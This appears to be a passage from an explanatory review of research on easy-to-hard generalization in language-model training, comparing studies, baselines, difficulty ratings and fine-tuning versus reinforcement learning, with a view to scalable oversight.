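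With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe ranked a random safe sequence of computer commands above a random malicious one 87% of the time. With the 8B version, it did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On statements by politicians and other public figures, the probe's judgments matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. The probe was also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about math solutions.

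Canavan and colleagues also tested several other methods, but none was reliable across all their challenges. They argue that earlier datasets made such methods look better than they are because those datasets rarely contained a feature more prominent to the model than truth. They did not test supervised fine-tuning, so their results are more relevant to the explanation than to the scores that Hase and colleagues or Sun and colleagues obtained.

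*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research tasks where, unlike in these experiments, nobody has correct answers that would reveal a failure. Confirming that easy training works on such a task requires some way to judge the results. The paper suggests scalable oversight, which easy training data was supposed to make less necessary.

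## Why the studies disagree

In November 2025, Kordi and colleagues published the closest retest of the Easy2Hard-Bench training experiment. They used six benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks) and MuSR (questions about clues in long stories, such as murder mysteries). They used IRT to rate each problem's difficulty from language models' results, then split each benchmark into ten difficulty bins of equal size. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and compared each result with the same model's zero-shot baseline.

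Generalization was again strongest between neighboring bins and weakened in both directions as the difficulty gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a 14B Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on other easy bins, but its performance fell rapidly from the middle of the range upward. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions than it had been before training. These were real losses, whereas negative gains in Easy2Hard-Bench could reflect a strong mixed-difficulty baseline.

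The results differed by benchmark. Training on ARC had almost no effect in any bin. On GSM8K, the gains carried over moderately well for Qwen models, but Llama models didn't improve in most bins. Small bins may account for some of these differences, since an ARC bin has only 117 questions and an MMLU-Pro bin has about 1,200. But GSM8K's bins are nearly as small as ARC's, and the Qwen models still improved. The pattern was broadly similar for models from 1B to 14B parameters, and the researchers expect it to hold for larger models, which they didn't test.

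Kordi and colleagues say their results challenge the claims of Hase and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues. The findings conflict partly because the studies compare their models with different baselines.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose a model scores 40% on hard problems without training, 50% after training on hard problems, and 49% after training on a mix of all difficulties. Training on somewhat easier problems raises its score to 47%, and training on much easier ones to 43%. These numbers are invented, but each row of the table uses a measure from one of the studies.

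| Measure | Narrower gap (47%) | Wider gap (43%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGR, as in Hase and colleagues | 70% | 30% |
| Against the mixed-difficulty baseline, as in Ding and colleagues | −2 points | −6 points |
| Against the zero-shot baseline, as in Kordi and colleagues | +7 points | +3 points |

With the narrower gap, two papers could study the same model and both be right, one reporting that easy data recovers most of the benefit of hard data and the other that easy data is worse than a random mix. The choice of baseline could therefore explain much of the contrast between SGRs of 70% to 100% and the negative gains in Easy2Hard-Bench. It can't explain the effect of the difficulty gap, because all three measures fall as the gap widens. It also can't explain scores below the zero-shot baseline, because those would make SGR negative too. If easy training brought the model down to 38%, for example,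 SGR would be −20%.

Nobody can convert one study's results exactly into another's measure. Kordi and colleagues leave out the cells where the training and test bins are the same, because the model would be tested on its own training problems, but those cells would supply the "hard" score in SGR. A score from training on a neighboring bin could be used instead, but that training would probably help less, which would make SGR look too high. The Easy2Hard-Bench maps also leave out the zero-shot score, which is needed to calculate SGR.

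The zero-shot baselines aren't comparable either. The model that Hase and colleagues used did very badly on GSM8K until it saw a few examples. Kordi and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to answer questions in a suitable form. If easy examples mostly draw out existing ability, instruction tuning may already have drawn out much of it, leaving less for the easy bin to add.

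A defender of easy data can object that the random mix and the hard-trained score in SGR both require correct answers to hard problems, which people may be unable to supply in scalable oversight. On this view, easy training only has to do better than no training.

A critic can answer that Kordi and colleagues made that comparison, and easy training sometimes did worse. The mixed baseline is also useful to anyone who can label some hard problems. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own solutions and learns from a teacher model's judgment of them. It found that models trained only on very hard math problems, or only on GSM8K, generally did worse than models trained on a more diverse mixture.

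### Hard for people or hard for the model

Kordi and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalization because those studies relied on human ideas of difficulty. For example, a third-grade science question in ARC asks what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A postgraduate question about a method of depositing thin films was in the easiest bin of its dataset.

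If the school grade of many problems doesn't match how hard they are for the model, an "easy" training set chosen by grade contains some hard problems, and the "hard" test set contains some easy ones. The difficulty gap is then smaller than it looks, so generalization across it seems stronger than it is.

The weak correlations between human measures and IRT ratings fit this account. The strongest, on MATH, was with answer length, which is only a stand-in for a person's judgment. On MMLU-Pro, longer answers went with slightly easier problems, with a correlation of −0.28. But the MATH comparison used only problems from level 5, the hardest. Human and model ratings might agree better across all five levels, where difficulty varies more.

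The restriction to level 5 also limits what the study can show about Sun and colleagues' results, because they would have classed even the problems in its "easiest" MATH bin as hard.

The source of the ratings probably explains less of the disagreement than Kordi and colleagues suggest. Ding and colleagues found a ridge with human ratings on AMC and Lichess, and Hase and colleagues included a model-based measure among their seven measures of difficulty. The number of bins may matter more. With ten bins, researchers can train on the easiest tenth and test on the hardest, whereas a split into high-school and college questions covers a fairly small gap in difficulty. When Hase and colleagues trained on third-grade questions instead, SGR fell to 57%.

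Some of the hardest problems may also look hard only because the answer key is wrong. If able models answer a problem correctly but the key marks them wrong, IRT gives it a high difficulty rating, just as it would a problem that really is hard. Models trained on the hardest bin would then learn some wrong answers, and models tested on it would be graded against them. This could produce poor generalization in both directions even if difficulty had no effect.

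Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest bins by hand and found no systematic mislabeling. In GSM8K's hardest bin they found five wrong answers, less than 4% of the problems. They give no count for the easier bins, so it is unclear whether errors are more common in the harder ones. Still, five errors can't explain a decline across several bins.

Other problems may be hard for reasons that have little to do with their subject. MMLU-Pro's hardest bin includes a high-school statistics question about the smallest sample that gives a poll a margin of error of 2.5%. The usual formula gives 1,536.64, so the answer is 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the choices. A model could use the right formula and still answer wrong by rounding down.

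### Human difficulty inside the model

Human difficulty ratings may correspond to something that models represent internally. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on the internal activations of 60 models to predict Easy2Hard-Bench ratings. The best probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the ratings for AMC, which come from people, but only at 0.58 with those for GSM8K, which come from models.

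They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on 8,890 competition problems and fitted new probes after every step. The model's accuracy on a separate math test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. During training, the AMC probes stayed as accurate or improved, while the GSM8K probes got worse in many layers, by up to 50%. The researchers conclude that human ratings capture a stable signal and that model-based ratings go out of date as models improve.

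That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratings' source from the effect of the problems. AMC problems range from simple arithmetic to national competition level, so they should be easier to rank than GSM8K's, which are all grade-school word problems with imprecise ratings. The reinforcement learning also used competition problems, which resemble AMC more than GSM8K. A better test would compare human and model ratings of the same problems. The result during training also comes from a single run of one small model.

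The usefulness of easy-to-hard generalization for oversight depends largely on how hard the problems that people can't label are for the model. If they are no harder for the model than the ones people can label, training on the labeled ones may work well, even if performance drops steeply on problems the model does find harder. A critic can reply that nobody should count on this, because the problems people can't label may also be very hard for the model.

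### What fine-tuning can damage

The losses below the zero-shot baseline may come more from the training method than from difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on MATH's own solutions or final answers, every model scored well below its zero-shot baseline. They replaced the solutions with correct ones that Qwen and Llama models had written, so that the training text would look more like the models' own. They describe this fix only for MATH.

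*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar damage from fine-tuning on another model's text that was unrelated to the tests. The models mostly kept their scores on a multiple-choice exam and an instruction-following test, but some got much worse at math, especially on harder problems. An experimenter who trained a model on easy problems written in a style unfamiliar to the model could see the same drop on hard ones and wrongly blame the difficulty gap.

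This kind of damage could explain why some easy-trained models fell below zero-shot on hard problems. It doesn't easily explain why hard training hurt performance on easy questions, or why neighboring bins gave the best results. Hase and colleagues mostly used examples in a prompt, which can't cause lasting damage. This is probably one reason their results look better, although they also got good results by fine-tuning a small set of added weights.

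### Learning from the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of unfamiliar text, since the model learns from solutions it wrote itself. It also changes which problems are useful. Many recent studies use a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times and each solution's reward is compared with the group's average:

advantage = reward for this solution − average reward for the group

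A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct solutions get an advantage of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used GRPO to train models on a tenth of the available problems, chosen in four ways. They rated each problem's difficulty by how often the model failed it before training. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on GSM8K's regular test problems.

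| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Medium difficulty | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |

The hardest problems always gave the largest gain, but they beat a random selection by only 1 to 5 points. The choice of problems mattered least for Llama, which started out much weaker and sometimes failed even the easiest problems, so it could still learn from them. On a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, the hardest problems beat a random selection by 4 to 15 points, though the test had only about 125 problems.

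Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on the hardest problems improved on AIME 2025, a much harder math competition. Its score rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, which is one more question out of 15.

This is nearly the opposite of what Ding and colleagues found on GSM8K, where models did worse after training on the harder bins than after training on a random mix. The training method may well explain the difference, but the models and difficulty ratings also differed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares training methods more directly, by training Qwen models on simpler planning tasks and testing them on more complex ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the complex tasks, and GRPO worked best. But planning tasks get harder mainly by getting longer, so the result may not apply to problems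 that need new ideas.

Hard data can also be better for fine-tuning, depending on what researchers measure. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of problems in which the harder one requires everything the easier one does and more. For example, the easy problem asks how many bedrooms two houses have, and the hard one asks how many windows those bedrooms have. Their consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy problem given that it solves the hard one. Suppose a model solves the hard problem 80% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time in one pair, and 20% and 60% in another. Its consistency is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 84%.

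When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems, consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard problems alone. This doesn't conflict with the results of Hase and colleagues, who didn't measure consistency, because a model can become more consistent without solving more hard problems.

### Reinforcement learning results from 2026

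Later studies disagree about whether easy or hard problems are better for reinforcement learning. Much of this disagreement may come from differences in how often the models could solve the "hard" problems before training.

*Chart-RL* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts. Accuracy on the hard training tasks began at about 20%, high enough to produce some correct answers to learn from. Training on the hard tasks improved scores on two tests by 16.8% and 11.5% relative to the original model, while training on easy tasks lowered both by about 1%. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* used smaller models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and found that GRPO did not reliably help them solve the hardest math problems. Training only on the easier problems matched the accuracy of training on all of them at every difficulty, in about 45% of the steps.

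*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning generalizes better because it learns mainly from problems of medium difficulty, which the model solves on some attempts but not others. Supervised fine-tuning learns from every example, even unsuitable ones. This would also explain why the hardest tenth of GSM8K worked so well for Pikus and colleagues, since the models could still solve some of those problems.

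However, occasionally solving a hard problem isn't always enough for a model to learn from it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found many hard problems that models kept solving some of the time throughout training without improving. The correct solutions often contained poor reasoning, so the reward may have reinforced lucky answers. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on single hard problems mostly strengthened internal features linked to words such as "therefore" and "so". The answers got longer, but the strengthened features had little to do with mathematical content.

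Training on easy tasks can produce large gains when a model first has to learn how a task works. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a 7B model on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, and its score on hard tasks rose by 60.1 points. The paper attributes this to the model adapting to the environment. In BabyAI, a simulated world where the model follows instructions, training on easy tasks and then hard ones worked best, beating training on easy tasks alone by 2.0 points and on hard tasks alone by 3.3.

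The choice of metric can also reverse a study's conclusion. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) found that models improved mostly on problems that were already easy for them. Training on hard problems led to limited improvement in reward, but it increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts, while training on easy problems reduced that share. Models trained on hard problems also gradually lost the ability to solve easy ones.

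The training method therefore explains much of the apparent conflict between Pikus and colleagues and the fine-tuning studies, but the difficulty gap still matters. A defender of easy data can point out that even GSM8K's hardest problems are grade-school problems, which people can label easily. They are hard only for the model, so the success of training on them doesn't show that anyone needs labels that people can't provide.

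A critic can answer that this convenience disappears as models improve. The problems a model solves only some of the time get harder, until people can no longer supply the answers the reward depends on. Training could continue where a computer can check the results, such as by running tests on a program. Other tasks would need an evaluator, which would face its own difficulty gap if it had learned only from problems people could label.
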